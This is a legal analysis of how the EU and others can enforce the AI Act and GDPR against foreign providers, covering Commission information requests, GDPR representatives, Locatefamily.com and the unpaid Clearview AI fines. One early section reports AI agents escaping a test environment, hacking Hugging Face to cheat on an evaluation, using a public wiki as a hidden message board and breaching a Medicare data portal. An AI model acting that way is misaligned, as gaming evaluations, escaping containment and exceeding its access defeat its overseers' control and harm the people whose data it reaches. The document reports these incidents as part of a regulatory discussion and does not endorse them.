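Euractiv gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, while *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives it for all the requests. Cornelißen also cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. This fits Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

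Virkkunen did not name the recipients. They seem likely to have included at least one Chinese provider, since Chinese companies offer general-purpose models in Europe and several have dealt less with Brussels than their American competitors have, but this is only an inference. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

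The requests are a real test of the Act's reach because they went to companies that had stayed out of contact. A large American developer with staff in Europe will answer a formal letter anyway, so the response of a developer with no European office, or its silence, will show more about what Article 91 can achieve.

The follow-up reported so far concerns two companies that were already talking to the Commission. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

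In the same month, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results.

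### The summer's incidents and the threat of a recall

The requests came during a series of incidents involving AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. On 5 September, it confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

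On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied, as quoted by Cornelißen, that it was high time for these providers "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Regnier was describing the Commission's powers and announced no plan to use them.

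OpenAI and Anthropic are also poor examples of providers beyond the EU's reach, since both have Irish subsidiaries. Much of what the EU has obtained from them came through cooperation. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that they had raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2 exempts testing and development before that point. A provider could therefore argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory,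 however much damage it does.

The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption also does not apply if the model was already on the EU market when it escaped, because further testing of a released model is not work on an unreleased one. If the provider had not yet released the model, the wording favours the provider, although it is difficult to see why lawmakers would have wanted the riskiest stage of a model's life to go unsupervised. Once the model is released, the Commission can at least ask whether the provider considered the escape in its risk assessment.

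Some of the attacks took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began, though the duties had applied for a year. A provider could also object to a fine for this earlier conduct. The objection would be weaker if the failure continued after that date, for example if the provider still had not reported an incident in September.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. According to press coverage that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known of the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Evidently, outsiders cannot always tell whether a company has met its legal duty to report on time.

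### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's government waited longer to learn of a breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

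OpenAI had announced plans for a Sydney office in 2025, so the delay probably had little to do with a lack of local presence. A gap in the law seems a better explanation. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to give notice of serious breaches of personal information they hold. Here that duty would fall on the body responsible for the portal's data, which may not know about the break-in, and not on the company whose agent broke in. Australia had no general AI law with a reporting duty like that in Article 55.

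A regulator cannot request information about an incident it has never heard of. A duty to report incidents would help the regulator even more with a provider that has no local office than with OpenAI, because the regulator has fewer other ways to find out about them. The duty would also be harder to enforce, since the regulator may never notice a foreign company that stays silent.

### The separate route for AI systems

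The EU has stronger powers when it treats the chatbot as an AI system. The AI Office and national authorities share supervision of these systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, as well as systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, including AI in regulated products and systems used by courts, police, border authorities or financial institutions. National market surveillance authorities also supervise systems built on another company's model.

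The chatbot company trained its own model, so it would normally deal with the AI Office. The amended Act lets the AI Office order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. The AI Office can also inspect business premises, but only in the EU, and call on the police if someone obstructs the visit.

The AI Office can enforce its orders with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The maximum is about €1.4 million a day for a provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion, and about €5,500 a day for one with €40 million. At that rate, the smaller provider would owe about €2 million after a year without responding. The AI Office would still have to collect the money, but it must also publish its decisions and name the company, so customers and investors in any country can read them.

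#### National authorities

The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79* begins when a national authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach of the Act, orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must take provisional measures, such as a national ban, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system in their own countries. The objection period is 30 days for practices that the Act bans.

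Until the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, national authorities can use this procedure mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities full access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. They can conduct some checks remotely, without travelling to the provider's country, but the provider still has to give them access.

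Under Article 79, the authority can give orders to someone other than the provider, which is an important advantage over the rules for models. The article uses the term "relevant operator", which includes deployers, importers and distributors. If a hospital in Lyon uses the chatbot, the French authority can order the hospital to stop.

#### Importers and distributors

An importer is a person or company in the EU that places an AI system on the EU market under a foreign company's name. If a Belgian software dealer brings an American recruitment tool into the EU, for example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23* requires the dealer to check first that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment, drawn up the documentation and appointed a representative. The dealer may not put the tool on the market if it has sufficient reason to think that the tool breaks the rules. It must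 also keep the instructions, the declaration of conformity and any certificate for ten years, and give the authorities what they need to check conformity.

Distributors are other firms in the supply chain that make a system available in the EU. If a system already on sale is faulty, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24* requires them to correct, withdraw or recall it, or to ensure that the provider or another responsible firm does. Article 23 contains no equivalent duty for importers, though an authority can order them to act under Article 79. Articles 23 and 24 start to apply on the same dates as Article 22.

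The authority gains a firm with an address, a bank account and a reason to be careful about which products it sells. Like a representative, the dealer probably cannot repair the tool, but it can stop supplying it. This route does not help with a chatbot that people use directly on a foreign website, since nobody in the EU imports it. An app store that offers the chatbot might count as a distributor, but the definition is unclear on this, and the duties in Article 24 cover only high-risk systems.

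#### Restricting access online

Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, gives national authorities a last resort against a website with no importer (EUR-Lex, 2024). The AI Act extends that law to AI systems. Authorities may buy a product under a false identity, take it apart to look for faults, and demand information about who owns a website. If a product poses a serious risk and no other effective means can eliminate it, they may order content about the product removed from a website or app, or require a warning to users. If nobody complies, they may require online service providers to restrict access to the site, and may ask third parties to help.

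Authorities can use this power without the provider's cooperation. EU lawmakers designed it for dangerous goods sold in online shops, but it fits a chatbot at least as well, because blocking the site stops the service itself as well as its sale. But the conditions are strict. The authority must assess how serious and how likely the danger is, and give the company at least ten working days to comment unless the matter is urgent. Member states may also require the authority to go through a court.

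The AI Office appears to have the same power over the systems it supervises, since it can fine companies that disobey measures taken under that part of the regulation. If so, it could seek to restrict access to the chatbot's website, even though Article 93 gives the Commission no such power over the model behind it. A company that only supplies a model for other businesses to build into their products would be harder to stop this way, because the authorities would have to act against those products one at a time.

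## Locatefamily.com and the GDPR representative

The AI Act's rules on representatives are too new to show how foreign companies will respond. The GDPR provides a longer record, because it has required many foreign companies to appoint a representative since May 2018. The first known fine for failing to do so went to Locatefamily.com, a website whose operator the authorities could not find.

### Which foreign companies need one

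Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people there or monitors their behaviour there.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body made up mainly of the national data protection authorities, looks for signs that a company intended to offer a service to people in the EU. A website that they can open is not enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) mention advertising aimed at an EU country, prices in a local currency, delivery to EU addresses and web domains such as ".de" or ".eu". In one example, the GDPR applies to a Turkish website because it sells photo albums in four languages, takes payment in euros and delivers to several EU countries. In another, the GDPR does not apply to a Swiss university's admissions, because the university admits anyone with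 the right qualifications and charges in Swiss francs. The GDPR would apply to summer courses that the university advertised at German and Austrian universities.

Monitoring includes tracking people online to target advertising, and the Board also lists personalised health and diet services as examples. The chatbot company in country A could therefore fall under the GDPR on two grounds. It offers Europeans a service, and if it builds up a record of their symptoms to advise them, it is probably monitoring them too.

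Article 27 requires companies that fall under Article 3(2) to appoint a representative in writing. The lawyer Seinen explains that the representative must be in a member state where some of the people whose data the company uses are located. Public bodies are exempt. So are companies whose use of personal data meets all three of these conditions: it is occasional, it involves no large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Many companies misread the first condition. Bell, in *Does the recent fine for a Canadian website without an EU representative*, points out that a company that handles personal data every day cannot claim the exemption just because few of its customers are European. Bell runs DataRep, which sells representation, but the EDPB takes the same view.

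The representative keeps a copy of the company's records of how it uses personal data and answers the authorities' requests for information. Unlike a representative under the AI Act, the GDPR representative also deals with members of the public, such as someone who wants the company to delete their address.

### One authority or all of them

Under Article 56, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with a lead authority in the country where it has its main or only one, even when complaints come from several countries. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and appointing a representative does not give it one. If users in Spain and Poland both complained about the chatbot, both countries' authorities could investigate and fine the company, and they would not have to reach the same conclusion.

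This gives foreign companies a reason to open a European office, and the threshold for an establishment is low. According to the EDPB, a single employee can be enough if the arrangement is stable. But without a lead authority, no authority has to take charge, and each can leave a difficult foreign company to the others.

### The search for the operator

Locatefamily.com offers to help people find lost relatives, friends and classmates. It publishes names, addresses and sometimes phone numbers, free for anyone to read. The site claims to list more than 350 million people, according to Lewis Silkin's *Hamlet once said to appoint an Art 27 rep or not* (2021). About 700,000 of them were Dutch, according to *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens beboet familiezoeksite*, an article in the Dutch magazine Security Management. Many did not know how their details had got there. The Dutch data protection authority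 worried that strangers could turn up at their doors.

Between May 2018 and July 2019, the authority received 19 complaints about Locatefamily.com, mostly from people whose deletion requests had been unsuccessful. According to Bird & Bird's *Fin(d)ing Dutch DPA imposes €525,000 fine for not having a GDPR representative*, the authority then wrote to Locatefamily.com, which replied that it was not in the EU, had no representative or business relations there, and offered no goods or services there. When the authority asked again where the operator was, Locatefamily.com said it was "puzzled" that anyone needed to know.

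The Dutch authority then consulted its counterparts in other member states, which had also received complaints but knew of no representative. A technical investigation showed that a Canadian company hosted the site, so the operator might also be Canadian. The Dutch authority asked Canada's privacy commissioner for help on behalf of itself and other European authorities (ten according to Bird & Bird, nine according to Lewis Silkin). The commissioner's office helped, but the Dutch decision still recorded no concrete clues to the operator's location.

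During the investigation, Locatefamily.com complied with some deletion requests from Ireland, France and the Netherlands. The authority could therefore reach the operator by email, but it had no name or address it could use to impose a legal obligation.

### The fine

In December 2020, the Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for having no representative. It also gave the site until 18 March 2021 to appoint one, with a penalty of €20,000 for every two weeks after that, up to €120,000. It announced both measures on 12 May 2021.

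The GDPR allowed a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever was higher. The authority chose the standard amount in its own fining policy and did not increase it, although the site had stopped answering letters. The additional penalty was small and would have reached its limit on 10 June 2021, twelve weeks after the deadline. After that date, staying silent would not have increased the amount the site owed.

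The site was fined for having no representative, not for publishing people's addresses without their knowledge, which was what most of them minded. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021) connects the two by explaining that people struggle to have their data deleted because the site has no representative. A missing representative is also much easier to prove than an unlawful use of data. The authority did not need to find out where the site had obtained 350 million addresses or see any of its records.

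As far as the authority knew, the site had not appointed a representative by the time of the announcement. Nothing published since seems to show that it has done so or paid any of the money. Bird & Bird put the total due at €645,000 and doubted the authority would collect it easily, since agreements on enforcing fines abroad are patchy and nobody knew which country to ask. The firm thought the authority would have a better chance if it found assets in the Netherlands, such as a bank account or money that a Dutch company owed the site.

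Bell was more hopeful, arguing that once there is a fine to collect, the authority may be able to use procedures in the operator's home country that were unavailable during the investigation, such as demanding information from the company that hosts the site. That could work only if a Canadian court or regulator agreed to back the Dutch demand.

The decision might not persuade a foreign court. PONT Data&Privacy's *(Almost) every non-EU organization is covered by the AVG, right?* (2021; AVG is the Dutch name for the GDPR) criticises the authority for barely explaining why the law applied. The authority relied on the site offering its services in nine EU countries and on complaints from those countries. But the complaints show only that the site listed Europeans, not that it offered them a service, which is the test under Article 3(2). There was better evidence on the home page, which displayed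 requests from people in named countries who were looking for someone, and on Twitter, where the site posted similar requests. Because the operator never contested the investigators' findings, the authority had little reason to argue the point in detail.

### Luxembourg closes a similar case

In a comparable case, Luxembourg's data protection authority did not try to impose a fine. A resident found that two American companies, Apollo and RocketReach, were collecting and selling their personal data. The resident asked both for the information the GDPR entitles people to receive, and neither answered satisfactorily. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Enforcement of EU data protection law against non-EU companies*, the authority dismissed the complaint because the companies had no representative in the EU, which in its view left it unable to investigate them or take effective measures.

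Noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, challenged the dismissals in court and lost. According to noyb's *Luxembourg* (2023), the tribunal rejected the RocketReach case because the company had since deleted the data. It rejected the Apollo case because the complainant could not prove they had sent Apollo's request form, which the company provides no copy of. On this account, neither decision depended on whether an authority may refuse to act against a company because it is abroad.

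Noyb asks whether Luxembourg would also spare a foreign driver a fine for living elsewhere. The comparison is a little unfair, since police can stop a driver who is in the country. But the authority could still have ruled that the companies had broken the law, as its Dutch counterpart did, and customers or other regulators could have used that ruling. By closing the case, it let the companies benefit from one breach of the GDPR while it was investigating another. The complainant concluded in a post to Full Disclosure, a computer security mailing list, that a company can evade the GDPR by not appointing a representative.

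### Does the representative answer for the company?

A representative would be far more useful to regulators and claimants if they could hold it responsible for the company's breaches. The GDPR is unclear about whether they can. Article 27 mostly describes a point of contact, and it preserves the right to take legal action against the company itself. But Recital 80, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles, says the representative should be "subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company does not comply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sets out the two possible readings, in which the representative either just passes on messages or is itself liable for the company's breaches.

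Under the EDPB's 2018 draft guidelines, authorities could fine representatives and hold them liable, according to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board provides clarifications on territorial scope of GDPR*. The final 2019 version refers instead to enforcement "through" a representative. Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope* predicted that this change would encourage more firms to act as representatives. A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* explains that representatives are now directly liable only for their own duties to keep records and answer requests for information. An authority can therefore send a company's fine to its representative, but must collect the money from the company.

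#### Rondon v LexisNexis

In May 2021, the High Court of England and Wales considered whether a company's GDPR representative can be sued for the company's breaches. World Compliance Inc, an American company, maintains a database that businesses use to screen people for links to money laundering and terrorist financing. Baldo Sansó Rondón objected to his profile in it. He sued World Compliance's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, for the American company's alleged breaches. LexisNexis asked the court to end the case, arguing that he had sued the wrong company.

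Rondón relied mainly on the last sentence of Recital 80. Lewis Silkin's *Standing in the shoes of controllers* (2021) describes his argument that the representative was the foreign company's local embodiment. His reading would have given people a defendant they could sue at home, which helps when the company that harmed them is on another continent. LexisNexis compared its role to that of a legal adviser, who speaks for a client without being liable for what the client did.

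The judge, Collins Rice, agreed with LexisNexis and struck out the claim. According to Bird & Bird, the judge described the representative's role as "ancillary but not alternative" to enforcement against the foreign company. A recital helps to interpret the articles but cannot create a system of liability that is not in them. The judge thought that lawmakers who wanted representatives to be liable would have said so clearly in the articles, and that the idea was too important to introduce through an "interpretative sidewind".

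This seems the better reading of the text. The rest of Recital 80 also supports it, since it says that appointing a representative does not affect the company's own liability. The stricter reading would also have made a representative answerable for a company it does not control. Before the appeal, JD Supra's *Further clarity on liability of local* warned that, depending on the result, the duty could become less practical and more expensive. Global Data Review's *LexisNexis article 27 liability case settles* reported that the parties settled before the hearing, so the Court of Appeal never ruled.

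The judgment interprets the EU's text as it applied before Brexit, but it does not bind courts in the EU. The AI Act does not specify whether a representative is liable for a provider's breaches. If EU courts followed the judgment's reasoning, representatives under the Act would not be liable for them either.

### How many companies comply

Bell reports research by DataRep on American companies in the Privacy Shield, a former arrangement under which they publicly promised to protect data they received from the EU. More than 90% of those with no European location had not appointed a representative. DataRep has a commercial interest in finding a large gap. The companies had volunteered to follow European data protection principles, so most of them were probably not trying to escape the law. Bell attributes the gap to small companies relying on articles that European lawyers write for European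 readers, who do not need a representative.

In *Commentary on Dutch DPA's fine for not appointing an EU representative*, Sator and Mätzler agree that the vast majority of foreign companies had not appointed a representative by 2021, and suggest that some knew about the duty and accepted the risk. Mätzler founded Prighter and so shares DataRep's commercial interest.

The European Commission has asked the EDPB to ensure effective action against operators in other countries, particularly over missing representatives, in a request quoted in DPO Consulting's *GDPR Representative*. The same firm writes that sanctions have multiplied since, and Bell's *GDPR EU representative enforcement continues* also finds that regulators increasingly fine foreign companies for failing to appoint a representative. These sources are again firms that profit when companies worry about fines, and more fines do not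 show that authorities collect them.

The authorities seem to have been unsure, from the text of the GDPR alone, how to enforce it against companies outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In 2020–2021, when the GDPR had already applied for at least a year and a half, the Board commissioned outside experts to examine the problem. It published the result as the *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023). JD Supra's *EDPB updates the guidelines on data* summarises the study's subject as how national authorities can use their powers to investigate and enforce against such companies. The Board stresses that the study does not necessarily reflect its official position.

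### A contact point for the willing

Counsel for LexisNexis told the High Court that "the bad guys do not appoint Article 27 representatives", and the judge similarly called an appointment a signal of good intent. On this view, the duty gives regulators a contact only at companies that would have answered them anyway.

The Privacy Shield figure complicates that view because it suggests that many companies are neither diligent nor evasive. Many of them would probably appoint a representative if an authority wrote to them, since it costs little and they have European customers to lose. Some companies, such as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, appoint one only after regulators take an interest. For such companies, the duty works as Bell describes, by giving the authority an obvious breach to raise first. Sator and Mätzler note that anyone can spot the breach by reading a company's privacy policy.

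Locatefamily.com's breach was easy to prove, but that did not help authorities enforce the law because the company had no European office to lose and no public identity to protect. Sator and Mätzler add that authorities can ban a company from using data or suspend the flow of data to it. A suspension works well when a firm in the EU is sending the data, because the authority can order that firm to stop. A site that gathers addresses from public records and social media has no EU firm under contract to supply them, and it can ignore a ban as easily as a fine.

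People listed on the site may have more success asking a search engine to remove links to it. In its 2014 Google ruling, the EU's Court of Justice gave people the right to request the removal of certain results that appear when someone searches for their name. Their addresses would stay on Locatefamily.com, but a stranger searching for their name on Google would be less likely to find them. Google has offices in Europe, and a data protection authority can order it to comply if it refuses.

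## Clearview AI and the fines that were not paid

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has an office address in Manhattan and contested the Italian proceedings against it in writing, whereas the Dutch authority never found out who ran Locatefamily.com. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, the UK, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed roughly €100 million in fines and penalties on Clearview, which has apparently paid none of it.

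### What Clearview does and why European law applied

Clearview's software collects photographs of faces from public web pages and social media. Algorithms convert each face into a set of numbers, which the company stores in a searchable database. When a police officer uploads a picture of a suspect, the system looks for faces with similar numbers and returns the photographs with links to the pages they came from. Clearview sells access to clients in national security and criminal law enforcement, according to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), an appeal ruling by the UK's Upper Tribunal.

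Clearview's database held more than 10 billion images in early 2022, and Privacy Company's *Extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR in light of Clearview AI’s recent fine* (2024) gives a figure of 50 billion. *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, notes that a photograph stays in the database even after its owner removes the original from the web.

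Clearview told the Garante that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no branch or customers in the EU and blocked visitors with European internet addresses. It also denied monitoring anyone. It said that a search produced a snapshot of what was on the web, much like a Google search, and that the police who used the results were responsible for anything that followed.

The Garante replied that Clearview had offered its service in Europe. European government agencies had held trial accounts until March 2020, and Swedish police had used the software. Clearview's privacy policy had told residents of the European Economic Area how to complain to their national authorities. The company removed its references to the GDPR around 20 March 2021, eleven days after the Garante's first letter.

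Those past dealings could not easily justify orders about what Clearview was still doing in 2022, so the finding that it monitored people's behaviour mattered more. Clearview keeps adding photographs, so a search can return pictures of the same person taken years apart. The Dutch authority reasoned similarly. As Privacy Company explains, a steady supply of photographs with location data can reveal where someone lives and works. The comparison with Google did little to help Clearview, because the EU's Court of Justice had said in its 2014 Google ruling that the results of searching a person's name can add up to a profile of them.

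The Garante established this without access to Clearview's servers. Complainants had asked the company for their data, and its replies to three of them listed three, thirteen and nine photographs. A patent application described how the system worked, and other European authorities shared what they had found. A regulator could gather similar evidence about the foreign chatbot that recommends wrong doses, but it would rarely find the cause of the fault in patents or replies to users.

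### The decisions

Because Clearview has no lead authority in the EU, each national authority acted on its own.

| Country and date | Fine | Orders | Further penalties | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and using data on people in Italy, delete it, appoint an EU representative | No daily penalty, but ignoring the ban is a crime | No payment or compliance reported |
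| UK, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and using UK residents' data, delete it | None so far | Under appeal |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete | None reported | No payment or compliance reported |
| France, 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data without a legal basis, delete it | €100,000 a day, from which came a penalty of €5.2 million in April 2023 | No payment or compliance reported |
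| Netherlands, 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders that effectively require it to end its current operations in the EU | Up to €5.1 million | No payment or compliance reported |

The Garante had no figures for Clearview's turnover and chose €20 million, the highest fixed amount in the GDPR. This included €600,000 for having no representative. The Garante offered to settle for half if Clearview complied and paid within 60 days.

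France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to obey its orders. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, the company sent no proof that it had complied. The CNIL then imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million, which covers 52 days at the daily rate given in IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. The penalty was for ignoring the orders, although Fortune (2024) described it as a punishment for not paying the first fine.

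The Dutch orders, summarised in the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), carried their own penalties. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, and the authority says the company can therefore no longer appeal.

The Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia investigated what happened to the fines. In April 2025, Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* reported that Clearview had paid nothing and did not appear to have deleted Europeans' data. CyberInsider reported the same six months later in its coverage of a new complaint against the company, and no report seems to mention any payment. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová called the case a test of Europe's means of enforcing the GDPR and said the test was going badly.

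### Why an American court will not collect

Greece's tax authority normally collects fines like this one, but the Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not even register the fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. The remaining option is to seek payment through the American courts, since Clearview's money is presumably in the United States.

American courts have long refused to enforce foreign penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a private person. A GDPR fine punishes, and the state keeps the money. Courts generally also refuse to enforce foreign governments' tax and other public-law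 claims, and European courts are no more willing to collect American fines.

Legislation does not provide an exception to the rule. Most American states, including New York, have statutes for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude taxes, fines and other penalties. A regulator's decision is also not usually a court judgment. Solomon reports that a 2021 study for the EDPB similarly concluded that many countries, including the United States, regard GDPR fines as public-law matters and would enforce them only under a treaty. No such treaty exists between the United States and EU countries.

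A private claim might be easier to enforce in the United States than a regulator's fine. If an Italian won damages from Clearview in an Italian court, an American judge could treat the award as compensation rather than a penalty. The judge would still ask whether the Italian court had jurisdiction over a company with no business in Italy, and whether Clearview had received proper notice.

Regulators have found it surprisingly hard to notify Clearview of their decisions. The Greek regulator sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, the consulate recorded that no representative of Clearview had come to collect the document. Italy also tried through its New York consulate and got no reply. The Italian state's lawyers then suggested hiring an American law firm.

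#### The Italian regulator's hope

Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante, was still optimistic about collecting the fine in 2025. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that he was working with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that a US judge could then order the company to comply.

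Notification would only stop Clearview from claiming that it had never received the decision. The recognition statutes would still exclude the fine, and they do not cover the order to delete Italians' data either, because it is not a money judgment. A judge could in principle enforce that order out of comity, the respect that courts show to foreign law, but this seems very unlikely because it would mean carrying out an Italian regulator's public-law order against an American company on American soil. A 2006 statute, the US SAFE WEB Act, lets the FTC share information with foreign agencies and investigate for them, but does not authorise it to collect their fines. Scorza also regretted that there was no international convention to rely on, which rather undermines the hope.

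American judges can bind Clearview under American law. In May 2022, the company settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. Silicon UK's *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data* reports that the settlement restricts Clearview from selling or giving private companies in the US access to its database. In July 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a different settlement, with people whose photographs Clearview had used, because nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. These cases have put more legal pressure on Clearview than any European fine, but they concern the rights of Americans.

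### Directors, prosecutors and customers

The Dutch authority announced in September 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said in remarks quoted by DIGIT that directors are already liable if they know the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and choose not to.

Clearview replied publicly to the European decisions, so its directors could hardly deny knowing about them. But a fine on a director living in New York is as hard to collect there as a fine on the company. A fine would matter more to a director with property in Europe or plans to work there. The authority confirmed to Solomon that it was looking into the question but refused to release any documents, arguing that even the file names would reveal too much. It does not seem to have announced a result.

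Criminal law puts more pressure on individuals because the police can arrest them. Privacy Company pointed to France's 2024 arrest of Telegram's founder and wondered whether action against Clearview's management might also work better than fines. But France could arrest the founder because he had come to the country, and Clearview's executives can stay away from places where they might be arrested.

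On 28 October 2025, the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its data protection act. noyb argues that a criminal case would allow action against managers and the use of EU-wide procedures. Executives could face jail, particularly if they travelled to Europe.

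A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they may decide not to. Even if they charged an executive, the United States would be unlikely to extradite that person for conduct it does not regard as a crime. The threat of prison also does not appear to have changed Clearview's behavior in Italy. Anyone who ignores a ban like the Garante's already faces three months to two years in prison under Italian law, and the Garante reminded the company of this in 2022.

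Regulators have found it easier to act against Clearview's customers. The Swedish and Finnish regulators opened proceedings against their own police forces, which are within their jurisdiction, for using the software. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* reports that the Dutch authority warned that any Dutch organisation using Clearview could expect a heavy fine. If the company is telling the truth about having no European customers, the warning does not affect its current business, but it makes finding new customers there much harder. A regulator could use the same approach against a foreign AI model that hospitals or banks build into their services, but it would work less well against a chatbot that people use privately at home.

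### The British appeal

In CyberInsider's account, Clearview appealed only in the UK and ignored the decisions elsewhere. The case concerns whether the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, had the power to fine the company. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, so the courts are interpreting nearly the same text as the EU authorities.

Clearview won in the First-tier Tribunal in October 2023. The tribunal accepted that the company's work was connected with monitoring people in Britain, but held that services to foreign law enforcement and government agencies were outside the law's subject matter.

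The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling on 6 October 2025. The GDPR does not apply to activities over which EU member states have reserved control to themselves, and the judges rejected Clearview's argument that this exclusion protects private companies that help foreign states with police and security work. They interpreted monitoring broadly, so that it can include automatically collecting and sorting data that someone may later use to profile a person, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose own data processing is related to monitoring by somebody else, such as its clients. If that stands, a foreign AI company that supplies data for others to profile people in Britain could fall under British law without doing any profiling itself.

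The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not seem to have ruled yet. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before the court:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK;
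- whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients;
- whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the UK GDPR.

Rijo takes these from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case. The charity says Clearview must lose the whole appeal if the answer to the first question is yes.

Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The company has apparently carried on for years without obeying similar orders from the EU, so the claim can be true only if it expects to have to obey a British one. Obeying would certainly be difficult. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has said that deleting the data of French residents is impossible because a photograph does not reveal whether someone is French.

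That excuse is only partly convincing. Clearview can find a person who sends in a photograph. It offered to delete the pictures of two Italian complainants and told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data. Removing everyone in a country is much harder, because Clearview would have to guess who lives there from web addresses, captions and location data. It would either miss many people or delete far more than the order required.

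If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the fine and the orders were justified. If the tribunal upholds the fine, the ICO would then have to collect £7.5 million in New York, where a British fine is no easier to enforce than a Greek one.

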